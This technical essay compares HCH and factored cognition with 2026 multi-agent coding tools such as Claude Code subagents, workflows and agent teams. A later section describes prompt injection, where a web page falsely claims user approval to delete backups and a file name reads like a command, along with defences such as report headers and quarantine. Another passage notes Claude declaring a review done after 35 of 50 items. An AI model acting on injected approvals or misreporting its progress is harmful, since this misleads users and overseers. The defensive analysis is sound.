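fork: H(T + q)

HCH sets no limit on what a question may contain, so a fork is formally a legitimate call in which the asker has pasted its entire context into the question. This would be pointless in Ought's version, where no worker could read 120,000 tokens in 15 minutes, but a language model can read that much in the time.

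A fresh subagent is still closer to an HCH node than a fork is, because Hugh consults copies of himself at the start of a task, whereas a fork copies the asker halfway through one. Forking is more like Ought's relay, in which each worker continues from the previous worker's notes, except that three workers continue from the same notes at once. Forking also loses much of what factored cognition was meant to provide. Each fork starts with 120,000 tokens in its context, so the sub-task requires at least as much reading as the original. The forks' mistakes are less independent, and anyone who wants to know exactly what a fork was responding to has to read the entire conversation. Claude Code also doesn't let forks start further forks, so forking can't be repeated at each level of a tree.

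However, a fork resembles its parent more closely than many fresh subagents do. It has the parent's model, tools and system prompt, while a fresh subagent in Claude Code has its own system prompt and often fewer tools. Claude Code's options therefore tend to meet either HCH's requirement that the question be self-contained or its requirement that the helper be the same as the asker. OpenAI's developer interface can come closer to meeting both. All agents in a run share one model and one set of tools, and if the lead sets fork_turns to "none", the subagent starts without the lead's history and has to rely on the question.

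## Whether delegation is recursive: identical nodes and nesting depth

The second test question sets two conditions. The same procedure must answer at every node, and that procedure must be able to call itself. A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If a hundred identical assistants may not delegate, the tree ends with them. In a company where a director asks managers and the managers ask clerks, questions travel down several layers, but each layer has a different job. Anthropic's research system of 2025 apparently met neither condition. The products of 2026 are harder to classify because users can now change both how the nodes are made up and how deep the tree goes.

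### Different prompts, tools and models

OpenAI has published two sample set-ups for reviewing a proposed code change, which differ in how they specialise the agents. In the Codex sample, as of mid-2026, three specialist agents each have a configuration file with standing instructions. The code explorer runs on GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, the reviewer on GPT-5.4, and the documentation checker on GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI recommends making such agents "narrow and opinionated". In the sample for OpenAI's developer interface, as of November 2026, the request is for three agents, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. All three use the lead's model and tools, and they get their specialities from the task rather than from a configuration file.

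The developer interface is easy to fit to HCH. Hugh can ask a copy to check some code only for security holes, and the copy is still Hugh. If the parent writes the instruction about the helper's role, that instruction is part of the question Q.

A Codex specialist follows instructions that somebody wrote before the question existed. It is still possible to force it into the equation. Attach a label i to each question to name the specialist, and define one procedure that reads the label and then behaves like that specialist:

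H((i, Q), M) = Hᵢ(Q, M)

Every node now runs H. But the same construction works for any mixture of prompts, tools and models, and would even make the director and the clerks a single procedure. A formal test of sameness is therefore too easy to pass, and a more useful question is what HCH gains from identical nodes.

Using the same person, Hugh, at every node of HCH has at least two advantages. Hugh can predict what his helpers will do, because he knows roughly what he could do with a question himself, and anyone deciding whether to trust the tree has only one person to examine.

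Giving a subagent a different prompt from its parent's weakens both advantages a little. The same model still makes the judgements, but the parent may not have the subagent's exact instructions. In Claude Code, the parent chooses among subagents from short descriptions, and a subagent's full system prompt loads only when that subagent runs.

Using a different model for the subagents is a larger departure from HCH. Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of its research system paired a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. Opus had to estimate what Sonnet could do, and someone who had examined only Opus would know little about how Sonnet did its share of the work. Weaker helpers do have a precedent in amplification, where the model X starts out much less capable than the person H who consults it. The Opus and Sonnet pairing resembles one round of amplification, with Opus as H and Sonnet as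 X, but without the training step.

Claude Code's defaults have moved towards using one model throughout. Explore, its built-in subagent for searching code, used to run on Haiku, Anthropic's small model. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic changed it to inherit the session's model, capped at Opus (Anthropic, 2026). By November, most subagents inherited the model of the agent that started them, although users could set another model in a subagent's definition and Claude could choose one for a single task.

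A subagent by default inherits its model from the agent that starts it, so a change of model can carry down through a deeper tree. In Anthropic's example, an Opus conversation starts a reviewer on Haiku, and the reviewer's own subagents also run on Haiku unless someone has specified otherwise. Every node from the reviewer down then runs on the same model, while the conversation that consults the reviewer runs on Opus.

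Some differences in tools matter more than others. Claude Code's subagents, other than forks, lack the tool for asking the user questions. This fits HCH well, because a copy of Hugh can reply only to whoever consulted it. Explore's lack of editing tools is a more serious difference, because it means Explore can do fewer kinds of work than its parent. A subagent without the Agent tool, which starts other subagents, no longer resembles a copy of Hugh in HCH, because the procedure then cannot call itself.

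It matters why a subagent lacks the delegation tool. Claude Code withholds the tool from ordinary subagents at the depth limit. The same subagent would have had it one layer higher, so it is in the position of a bottom worker in Ought's finite tree. But a user can also remove the tool from a particular type of subagent, as Anthropic suggests for a reviewer that should stay read-only. That reviewer could not delegate at any depth, so it serves as a tool for its manager.

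Claude Code can apparently be configured to resemble HCH much more closely than it does by default. A user can run a session as a custom agent, which gives the lead that agent's system prompt, model and tool restrictions. If the agent's prompt told it to delegate only to its own type, every node would have the same prompt and, by default, the same model. Their tools would still differ slightly, because Claude Code gives background subagents a reduced set. Anthropic, however, recommends designing each subagent to excel at one specific task.

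### Depth limits in 2026

Claude Code's subagents originally could not start subagents. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a vendor's blog post, Anthropic's documentation still ruled this out when the feature arrived. Anthropic's *v2.1.172*, the release note of 10 June, announced it in one line. Anthropic then changed the limits four more times in two months:

| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Code |
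|---|---|
| 10 June | Subagents can start subagents, up to five layers deep |
| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 subagents by default |
| 21 July | Nesting is off by default, and at most 20 subagents can run at once |
| 24 July | Nesting is on again by default, up to three layers |
| 7 August | The limit of 200 per session is gone |

The default was still three layers in late November. Users can change it, and setting it to one turns nesting off.

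Anthropic's stated reasons for these limits all concern runaway growth. Anthropic (2026) explained in a weekly summary of new features that the five-layer limit was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". The limit of 200 was meant to stop "runaway delegation loops", and Anthropic removed it so that long sessions would no longer refuse new agents. These reasons don't imply that deep trees give worse answers, but they do suggest that Anthropic had trouble finding a limit that contained growth without getting in users' way.

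OpenAI was more cautious with Codex, which by default allowed one layer of subagents as of mid-2026. OpenAI advised users to keep this setting unless they needed recursion. It warned that with a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate can lead subagents to repeatedly spawn more subagents, using more tokens, time and resources on the user's computer. Limiting how many agents run at once only partly solves this, because total usage remains hard to predict.

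OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, is more permissive. In September 2026 it allowed five layers by default, and users could set any limit from one to five. OpenAI's developer interface had no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents in November 2026.

The defaults for depth and for simultaneous work vary independently:

| Product | Layers below the lead | Subagents running at once |
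|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session |
| Codex, mid-2026 | 1 | 6 open agent threads |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | 5 | 8 per parent |
| OpenAI's developer interface, November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 in the whole tree |

Codex allows one layer of delegation by default, so it gives at most one step of amplification. Recursion is still possible, because a user can raise the limit and let the same kind of agent delegate again.

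Anthropic and OpenAI document their limits on nesting depth but do not report how often real runs reach them. Indirect evidence suggests that the trees are shallow. As of mid-2026, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), an outside summary of a July release, describes new instructions for Claude not to start agents unless the user asks for them. A request to be "thorough" or to consider "multiple angles" is no longer enough on its own.

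The companies' examples of nesting stop at two layers. Anthropic describes a reviewer that starts a verifier for each problem it finds, and OpenAI shows a reviewer with a tester below it. Large runs may grow mostly by adding subagents to the same layer. Under Codex's default setting, the 360 subagents that one user reported from a single session would all have been in one layer. This evidence doesn't rule out deep runs, and Anthropic's decision to restore nesting three days after switching it off suggests that some users wanted it.

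### How large a tree can grow

Suppose a lead agent in Claude Code starts five subagents, each of these starts five more, and each of those does the same. The three layers contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. With the five layers that Anthropic allowed in June, the same pattern would give 3,905. The July limit of 200 subagents would have allowed the first three layers and only 45 of the 625 subagents in the fourth.

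The 155 can't all run at once in Claude Code under the default limit of 20. What happens depends partly on whether a parent waiting for its helpers counts as running. Anthropic doesn't specify this, but a waiting parent probably counts, because it normally doesn't finish until it has its helpers' results.

If waiting parents count toward the session's limit of 20 subagents, the five in the first layer leave 15 places for the 25 in the second. Once 15 of those have started, the other ten cannot start, and no second-layer subagent can delegate until an agent finishes. The tree then has 20 subagents instead of 155, unless some branches finish early. If waiting parents do not count, more of the tree can run, but the 125 subagents in the bottom layer still need at least seven batches.

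Claude Code doesn't arrange those batches itself. When the session is full, attempts to start a subagent fail with an instruction not to retry. The parent may then have to do the work alone, so the branch can end well above the depth limit. Whether an agent gets helpers therefore depends on how busy the rest of the session is, whereas in HCH a copy's access to the machine never depends on what other copies are doing.

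OpenClaw queues extra subagents in the same situation. According to OpenClaw, each parent has a separate limit of eight running subagents. With five children per node, no parent reaches that limit, so all 155 subagents could run at once if the computer and OpenClaw's other settings allow it. This is closer to HCH, where each person can consult the machine freely, but it offers little protection against a tree that grows too fast.

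OpenAI's developer interface sets no limit on nesting depth, but by default it allows only three active subagents in the whole tree. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a parent waiting for its subagent counts as active. If it does, the default limits depth to three in practice, because the third subagent in a chain can't start a fourth. Developers can raise the subagent limit as high as they like, though OpenAI recommends three for most work.

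These trees are tiny compared with the ones that people had in mind when they discussed HCH. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called cousin_it proposed a concrete version in which each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the next level, with ten levels in total. Counting the person at the top as the first level, this tree contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

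people, who do about 3 million years of thinking between them. If a product ran 20 agents at a time and each needed only one minute, a tree of this size would take about 106 years.

How long the human tree takes depends on how people ask their questions. If everyone sends all ten at once, the answer can reach the top in ten days. If everyone waits for each answer before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the answer takes the full 3 million years. HCH avoids this delay by assuming that no time passes while a person waits for an answer, which real products can't do.

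cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that this tree could solve. Christiano guessed that its abilities were in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at different levels of the tree would actually do all day. Nobody in the thread answered.

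The objection is serious because no one in the tree learns calculus. Somebody near the top would have to use results from a subject they don't understand and recognise which question to ask next. More levels provide more labour but don't give any one person more than a day to form a new concept. Language models partly avoid this problem, because every node already knows calculus from its training. A shallow tree of well-informed agents may therefore do much better than Christiano's numbers suggest on problems that use existing knowledge. The objection still applies to problems that need an idea none of the agents has, if developing that idea takes longer than one context allows.

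Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, doubted that consulting copies helps, since a faster machine could at most give Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, only sooner. This would be right if Hugh had unlimited time and memory, but with one day, or one context window, he may never reach that answer alone. For an AI agent, the gain from deeper delegation therefore depends on how much one agent can do before it reaches its limits, which is far more than Ought's workers could do in 15 minutes.

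### Why the questions have to shrink

Kennaway also asked how the recursion in HCH ends. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must respond to the same question in the same way. Each copy then asks its own machine, so no one ever works on the question.

The commenter Vaniver answered that some strategies fail like this, but others succeed. Hugh can answer any question that is simple enough and divide any other question into parts. To prove a theorem, he might ask for three lemmas that would make the proof easy. The copy that receives the first lemma might ask for three simpler ones, and a copy further down can prove one of those directly. Kennaway summarised the condition as a rule that Hugh may ask only questions "smaller" than his own, by some measure that can't decrease forever.

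Ought's multiplication example satisfies this condition. The first factor gets smaller at each step, for instance from 351 to 300 to 3, and is always a positive whole number, so the questions have to stop.

Circular questions are a different matter. Suppose a program contains two functions, f and g, that call each other and that nothing else calls. Hugh's rule is that a function is safe to delete if every function that calls it is safe to delete. To decide about f he asks about g, and to decide about g his copy asks about f:

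HCH(f) = HCH(g)

HCH(g) = HCH(f)

Both functions can be removed, but the equations are satisfied whether both answers are "yes" or both are "no". The definition of HCH doesn't determine which answers are right, even though Hugh's behaviour is completely specified. If Hugh's rule for g reversed the answer about f, no yes-or-no answers would satisfy the equations.

cousin_it worried about stranger solutions. HCH might return a "universal answer" so persuasive that anyone who reads it returns the same answer, which would make it consistent at every level. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the questions don't bottom out. If one of these solutions is bad, he wrote, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he would not count on a method to find the right one by itself.

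A depth limit removes the ambiguity. For a tree with n layers of helpers, the definition becomes:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q)

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

The first line is the base case, where H must answer without helpers. Each later line depends only on the one before it, so the definition isn't circular. In the same thread, Rafael Harth described HCHᴾ as the limit of a similar series. That series starts with a prediction of the person alone and needs another round of training for each level. In Claude Code, the lead corresponds to HCH₃ by default, and an ordinary subagent in the third layer corresponds to HCH₀. That subagent has no Agent tool, so it does the work itself and returns one summary.

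This guarantees an answer but not a correct one. Suppose the lead delegates the question about f. The first subagent asks a second one about g, and the second asks a third about f. The third has to decide for itself. If it searches the whole program and finds that nothing outside the pair uses either function, it passes "yes" back up the chain. If it stops after finding that g calls f, it answers "no", and the agents above may repeat that answer. A persuasive mistake by the last subagent can spread upwards in the same way.

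Anthropic's agents seem to have had a mild form of the problem that Vaniver described. On 7 July 2026, four weeks after nesting became available, Anthropic reported that subagents had become less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent. Because nesting was limited to five layers, a task passed down whole would eventually reach an agent that had to do it. The user would then pay for five agents when only one had done the work, and details could be lost at each of the four handoffs as the agents reworded the task.

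Ought's budgets deal with unchanged questions more systematically, because they run out even if the question never gets smaller. Claude Code's optional spending limit is a loose equivalent. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, a copy of the July release notes, lists a fix that made this limit cover background subagents. Once a session reaches the limit, Claude Code blocks new subagents and halts the background ones. All branches share the limit, however, so a wasteful branch can stop a useful one before it answers.

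Vaniver suggested that Hugh could also pass down the number of times the question had been divided, or the whole chain of questions above it, so that a copy could notice a loop. In OpenAI's developer interface, an agent's name, such as /root/reviewer/tester, includes the names of the agents above it, so it shows the depth but not necessarily the questions. Kennaway had asked whether the Hugh at the bottom knows that he is at the bottom. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent at the depth limit can see that it has no Agent tool. A fork at the limit still has the tool in its list, and finds out only when it tries to delegate and gets an error.

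The base case in these products also differs from the one in HCH. A worker at the bottom of Ought's tree receives a question that someone has made small enough to answer in 15 minutes. A Claude Code subagent at the depth limit may still receive a large question, because the limit applies to the number of layers, not to the difficulty of the question. The subagent can still search files, run programs and, when its context fills up, continue from a summary, as in Ought's relay. The bottom of a recursive tree can therefore consist of long stretches of ordinary single-agent work.

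## How answers are returned and combined

In HCH, Hugh reads each copy's answer and decides how to use it in his own. A parent agent in Claude Code can do the same. Since May 2026, it can also write a program that collects the answers and can have other agents check or vote on them before the parent sees them.

### Reports that the parent reads

By default, everything a Claude Code subagent reads and tries stays in its own context, and the parent gets only a final report. In its 2025 account of Research, Anthropic described subagents as "intelligent filters" that condense what they find for the lead. The parent doesn't see what they leave out, so if a subagent reports that no source gives a company's 2019 sales, the parent can't tell from the report whether the search was thorough or stopped after two pages.

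The parent can resume a Claude Code subagent and ask where it looked, since according to Anthropic a resumed subagent keeps its full history, including its tool calls and reasoning. This resembles a follow-up question in strong HCH. In Ought's version, a worker can also return to an agent's earlier state and ask something different, as if the first follow-up had never happened. But a resumed Claude Code subagent continues from the end of its history, so earlier follow-ups can affect later answers. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents can't be resumed, which makes them closer to weak HCH.

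A parent also needs to know how far to trust an answer. Ought warned that a worker can spoil the overall answer by not making clear how reliable a result is. In Claude Code, if a subagent stops at its turn limit, the parent sees that the output is partial. For subtler problems, the parent depends on what the subagent chose to write.

Longer reports would let the parent check more, but they would fill the context that delegation was supposed to keep clear. A finding can also lose detail each time an agent rewords it on the way to the lead.

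A subagent's output can get reworded as the coordinator passes it on, a problem Anthropic calls the "game of telephone". Its remedy is to have subagents save large outputs, such as code or long reports, in external storage and send the coordinator only a short reference. The coordinator can then pass on the reference without copying the text.

Such a reference works like a pointer in strong HCH. Ought wanted the data behind a pointer never to change, but another agent may be able to overwrite a file. If a parent forwards a reference without opening it, the parent hasn't judged the contents, and the final answer can include pages that the lead never read. Strong HCH also allows this, but it means that whoever wrote those pages has to be careful.

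### A program that collects the answers

A dynamic workflow is a JavaScript program that Claude writes for a particular task and that starts and coordinates subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the documentation as of late 2026, includes a short example that audits a web application. The application's route handlers, the pieces of code that respond to requests, should check that the user has logged in, and the audit looks for handlers that don't. In outline, the program is:

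```
found  = one agent: list the files that contain route handlers
                    (the reply must be a list of file names)
audits = for each file in found:
             one agent: look for missing login checks
return audits, without the empty entries
```

Suppose there are 60 files. After Claude writes the program, the user may be able to see a summary of its planned phases and read the code before approving it, depending on the permission settings. The program then runs in the background, separately from the conversation. It starts one agent to list the files and requires the reply in a fixed format. If the format is wrong, the agent can try again, up to five attempts in total.

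Next, the program starts one agent per file, with at most 16 running at once by default. The program stores each agent's report in a variable. When all the agents have finished, it removes empty entries and returns the rest. Only this final result enters Claude's context.

The format check doesn't cover the content, so if the first agent lists only 58 of the 60 files, its reply passes and no later step looks for the other two. The last line of the program also deletes the empty entries left by agents that fail or that the user stops. If three security audits fail, Claude gets 57 reports and no sign that any are missing. The three unaudited files could easily be mistaken for files without problems. The program could also return the names of the failed files, but the example doesn't.

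The user can inspect more of the run than Claude sees by default. A progress view shows each agent's full prompt, result and recent tool calls. Claude Code also saves the program to a file, so someone can check the plan before any agent starts. An orchestrator that decides turn by turn what to delegate has no complete plan to check in advance.

### What the parent gives up

A workflow is close to the merging program that Ought considered for its human workers. Let a₁ to aₖ be the answers to a worker's sub-questions, and let g be a program written before any of them exist. The two ways of combining the answers are:

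worker combines: answer = H(Q, a₁, …, aₖ)

program combines: answer = g(a₁, …, aₖ)

Ought noted that the program limits the worker to "tail-recursive" computations, in which the worker never regains control after handing over the sub-questions.

Suppose the application in the audit checks logins in one shared file, before requests reach any of the route handlers. An agent that looks only at its own file may well report a missing check. An orchestrator reading these reports one at a time might wonder by the third whether the check was somewhere else, and ask. The program instead collects all 60 false alarms. Claude may realise what happened when it reads them, but only after 61 agents have run.

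Workflows are less restrictive than Ought's option because the program can loop, branch and start more agents using earlier results. One of Anthropic's suggested workflows passes all the findings to a single agent, which ranks them and removes duplicates. This agent resembles the new worker whom Ought would bring in after each sub-answer. A model's judgement is therefore involved again, but the model follows instructions that Claude wrote before seeing any findings. Claude regains control when the workflow ends and can then write another.

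The program is better than a model at keeping track of work. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), by staff members Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, gives the example of Claude handling 35 of the 50 items in a security review and then saying the job was done. A program that loops over the items would go through all 50. In long tasks, Claude can also lose track of requirements as it repeatedly summarises its context.

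The same article suggests a way to sort more than 1,000 support tickets by severity, which is too many for one prompt. Agents compare two tickets at a time, and the program keeps track of the results. No agent needs to see the whole list, much as with pointers in strong HCH. But a workflow can start at most 1,000 agents, which limits how many tickets it can sort this way. With one agent per comparison, finding the most severe of 1,000 tickets in a knockout tournament takes 999 agents. Ranking all of them with merge sort could take 8,977.

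### Small errors in a large tree

Suppose an answer has 20 parts, all of which have to be right, and each part is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Unlike a program that only merges the parts, a parent that reads them can improve on this by correcting errors. If it corrects half of the wrong parts without introducing new errors, each part ends up right with probability 0.975, and the whole answer is right about 60% of the time.

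Many answers don't need every part to be right. A list of 20 companies with one mistake is still useful, whereas a proof with one false step may not be. Ought saw that the more calls a tree makes, the more likely it is that at least one fails, so a method that makes the tree more capable also needs to make it more reliable.

The usual remedy is redundancy. Suppose three checkers each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

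0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time, the same as one checker. The difference grows in a large tree. Suppose an answer has 20 parts that must all be right, and a single agent gets each part right with probability 0.95. The whole answer is then right about 36% of the time. If three independent agents answer each part and the majority answer wins, each part is right with probability 0.993, and the whole answer is right about 86% of the time. If the three agents always make the same errors, the figure stays at 36%, even with three times as many agents.

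### How deep research checks claims

Claude Code's built-in research workflow, /deep-research, uses both checking and voting. It runs web searches from several angles, then fetches sources and cross-checks them. Other agents try to refute the claims from those sources, and the workflow takes a vote on each claim. It then writes a report with citations, leaving out the claims that failed. If the checkers can't check a claim, for instance because of a rate limit, the report lists it as unverified. This is more careful than the route audit, which leaves failed agents out of its result.

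Anthropic doesn't specify how many votes each claim gets or how many it needs to pass. Someone reading the finished report can follow the citations for the claims that passed, but can't judge the claims that the workflow removed, which may include some that are surprising but true. If Hugh were writing the report, he would see the objection to each claim and could decide that it was weak.

Voting also wouldn't work in the original HCH, where asking the machine the same question three times produces three identical answers. Hugh would have to vary the question, perhaps by asking one copy to defend a claim and another to attack it. Language models can give different answers to the same question because their output is partly random, and voting on those answers helps more if their errors vary too.

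### How much another copy's vote is worth

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this directly. They ran three copies of the same model on a set of questions, using three small open models in turn. In one condition, the copies read each other's answers and revised their own. In the other, each copy reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors, three copies are worth

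n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This gives 3 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the copies are always right or wrong together.

After twelve rounds, the copies that had worked alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.4. The copies that had read each other's answers were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07. Both ranges come from questions on which the copies had disagreed at first, so they may overstate how independent the copies usually are. In three-round runs, copies that read each other's answers were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than copies that worked alone.

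HCH separates copies that work on different questions, and these results suggest the separation is useful in practice. They also cast some doubt on a selling point of dynamic workflows. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, agents approach a problem from independent angles, others try to refute their findings, and the run continues until the answers converge. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, 94 to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous after twelve rounds of reading each other's answers, compared with about 36% of those whose members worked alone. So agreement among agents that see each other's work is weak evidence that they are right. However, the models had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and debating an answer isn't the same as trying to refute it.

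Copies that never communicate can still agree on a mistake. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, analysed repeated answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to difficult multiple-choice science questions. The most common of 50 answers was wrong 42 to 60% of the time. To find out why the wrong answers agreed, they simulated samples that were independent but kept the model's preference for particular wrong answers to each question. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement.

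More votes can make the result worse on questions that a model usually gets wrong. If a model chooses the right one of two options 40% of the time, the majority of three independent samples is right about 35% of the time.

Using different models can help in choosing among candidate answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared several ways of choosing among twelve solutions that one model had produced for each of 30 competition mathematics problems. A majority vote among the candidates chose correctly on 11 problems, and scoring by a model chose correctly on 9. A panel of models from different developers, each solving the problem independently, led to the correct choice on 17, the most any method could have achieved with those candidates. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage over the majority vote was small and not statistically significant.

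HCH puts the same person at every node, but voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Claude Code's workflow agents normally use the session's model, so by default the agents that vote on a finding run on the same model that produced it. The program can assign another model to the checking stage, which would probably make the votes more useful and the tree less like HCH.

Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most correlated among more accurate models and among those with shared characteristics. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a panel of any size whose votes have correlation γ is worth at most 1/γ independent voters, or just over three at a correlation of 0.3.

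Checkers can also share a mistake because they read the same sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) found that when every retrieved text contained planted false information, three models from three companies were wrong 99% of the time, with an agreement score of 0.96. It attributes this to the shared context. A research workflow therefore gains more from a checker that looks for new sources than from another that rereads the page a claim came from.

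### Reports that try to give instructions

A subagent can pick up false claims of permission from a web page, as well as other false information. For example, a page might contain the claim that the user has approved deleting the old backups, and the subagent might copy this into its report. The parent might then treat the claim as permission, because it receives both the user's messages and the report as text in its context.

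To prevent this, Claude Code puts a header on each report that a subagent returns to its parent. The header states that any instructions or approvals in the report come from the subagent and carry no authority from the user. Claude Code also scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages or the start of a user's turn, and slightly alters such text so that it reads as ordinary content. If a report mentions settings that switch off permission checks, the scan adds a warning. Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether the content is malicious, and that the usual permission checks still apply to anything the parent does in response.

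A subagent does treat its parent's messages as instructions, within its own permissions. The header makes Claude Code more like HCH, where a copy also acts on the question it receives, while whoever asked treats the answer only as information.

The route audit shows how this distinction can fail. The program inserts the file names from the first agent's answer into the instructions for the later agents. If a file had a name that read like a command, the command would become part of another agent's question. In the mode where an automatic classifier reviews agents' actions, Claude Code partly guards against this by marking these prompts as text from a program, so they don't count as requests from the user. A stricter answer format, such as a field that allows only "yes" or "no", would also help because it would prevent an agent from returning a persuasive argument, though the answer could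 still be wrong.

In an HCH tree, a manipulative answer could do more damage than an ordinary mistake. If it persuades the copy that reads it, that copy may repeat the argument in its own answer to the next copy up, which is the same person and has the same weaknesses. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes rare random failures from "attacks", messages that reliably make a person stop cooperating. A large group can outvote one member who fails at random, but voting doesn't help if every copy sees the same successful attack, because they all fail.

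Christiano proposes breaking up the input so that no copy sees enough of it to be manipulated. He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up when a well-meaning person picks questions at random, including questions that arise while answering other ones. "When did this happen?" comes up in many investigations, so it is simple. If the group can reduce everything to questions simpler than the simplest attack on one person, every copy is safe. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He also expected someone to find a better definition of complexity.

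Claude Code's subagents don't have this protection, because they read whole web pages and files, which leaves plenty of room for an attack. For workflows that handle untrusted material, Anthropic recommends a "quarantine", in which the agents that read the material can't take high-privilege actions and other agents act on their reports. An attack can still corrupt a report, but it has to get past a second agent to do anything more.

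## Messages between agents, memory and shared files

Besides answering a delegated question, an agent in a 2026 product may be able to take follow-up questions, write to other agents, keep notes from earlier jobs and edit files that others are using. Strong HCH allows some of these channels, but others let one branch of the tree affect another without the parent knowing.

### Follow-up questions in strong HCH

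Suppose Hugh wants to know why a website is slow. In Ought's notation, he starts with @1, a pointer to an agent that hasn't received any messages. He sends his question to @1 and gets back the answer "the database is overloaded" and @2, a pointer to the agent as it is after answering. If he then asks @2 which query causes the load, he gets another answer and @3.

All three pointers keep working. Hugh can return to @2 and ask something else, and the agent will reply as if the question about the query had never come up. If an agent in state s receives message m, it produces a reply r and a new state s′:

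(r, s′) = H(s, m)

The old state s stays as it was. Programmers call data that behaves like this "functional".

Hugh can also put a pointer to an agent in a message. If he gives @2 to a second copy, that copy can question the first agent directly. The question creates a new state and doesn't affect anyone else, so Hugh's own @2 still leads to the agent as he left it.

Ought has this rule so that a worker only has to think about what helps the agent that asked. A worker whose notes will also reach a colleague, for example, has to decide whether to write them for the colleague or the parent.

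Under this rule, a product's channel fits strong HCH if it can't change what an agent tells its parent without the parent's involvement. Otherwise it is a side channel. Some informal accounts of strong HCH allow agents to talk directly and write to a shared memory, so nearly everything described below would fit. Ought's stricter version is more useful here because Ought gives a reason for it.

### Resumed and named subagents in Claude Code

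As of November 2026, a parent agent in Claude Code could resume a finished subagent by sending a message to its ID or name. A resumed subagent has only one current version, whereas Hugh in HCH has versions @1, @2 and @3.

This hardly matters while only the parent asks questions, because the parent knows what it has already asked. But according to Anthropic, a subagent with the messaging tool can also wake a finished agent. In an interactive session, the subagent then waits for the woken agent to report back to it. This is almost the same as using a pointer that Hugh passed on, except that the exchange stays in the woken agent's history.

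Suppose the lead had one subagent, "tracer", investigate the slow website and now has another, "fixer", working on the repair. Fixer asks tracer to assume that the database will move to a faster server. Later the lead asks tracer which query to fix first, and tracer bases its answer on the faster server. This is a side channel because the lead never saw the assumption.

Subagents find each other through a list of named agents they receive at startup. Claude names subagents only in sessions started with the agent teams feature enabled, and that feature is off by default. In an ordinary session, follow-ups therefore mostly come from the parent, and Claude Code stays fairly close to strong HCH. The parent can also correct a subagent in the middle of a task. Hugh can't do that, but unlike messages between subagents, these corrections don't bypass the parent.

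### Agent teams

In agent teams, siblings normally communicate with each other. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which one session leads and the others, called teammates, each have their own context window. Any teammate can message any other by name, and the user can write to a teammate without going through the lead.

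The team shares a task list if its agents have the necessary tools. The lead usually fills the list, and a teammate that finishes a task can claim the next free one. Claude Code locks a file during the claim so that two teammates can't take the same task. A task that depends on others becomes available once they are complete.

In HCH, a worker exists because somebody asked a question, and the answer goes back to whoever asked. In an agent team, a teammate may take a task from the list that another teammate's work has just unblocked, and may discuss it with two others before anything reaches the lead. The messages and the task list are therefore both side channels by design.

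Anthropic suggests using a team of five to find out why an app exits after one message. Each teammate investigates a different explanation and tries to disprove the others'. Anthropic argues that a single investigator tends to settle on the first plausible theory, and that a theory that survives attempts to disprove it is more likely to be right. The experiment by Batra and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because copies of a small model that read each other's answers usually ended up agreeing, whether or not they were right.

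Teams also cannot be nested, because a teammate can start ordinary subagents but not teammates of its own. Teams therefore add links between agents in the same layer, and any deeper layers consist of subagents.

### OpenAI's six actions

The multi-agent mode in OpenAI's developer interface gives agents six actions for working together. The first two columns follow OpenAI's documentation of November 2026:

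| Action | Effect | Compared with strong HCH |
|---|---|---|
| spawn_agent | Creates a subagent and gives it a first task | Matches an ordinary sub-question |
| followup_task | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes it | Matches a follow-up question, but the old state is no longer available |
| wait_agent | Waits for an update in the caller's mailbox | Needed only because real answers take time |
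| send_message | Queues a message without starting a new turn | Side channel when siblings use it |
| interrupt_agent | Stops another agent's current turn and keeps its context | No counterpart |
| list_agents | Returns the tree of agents, their statuses and the last task message each received | Partly matches Ought's "reflection" |

OpenAI doesn't limit agents to messaging or interrupting their own helpers, so sibling agents can apparently message and interrupt each other. In HCH, one copy can't stop another's work.

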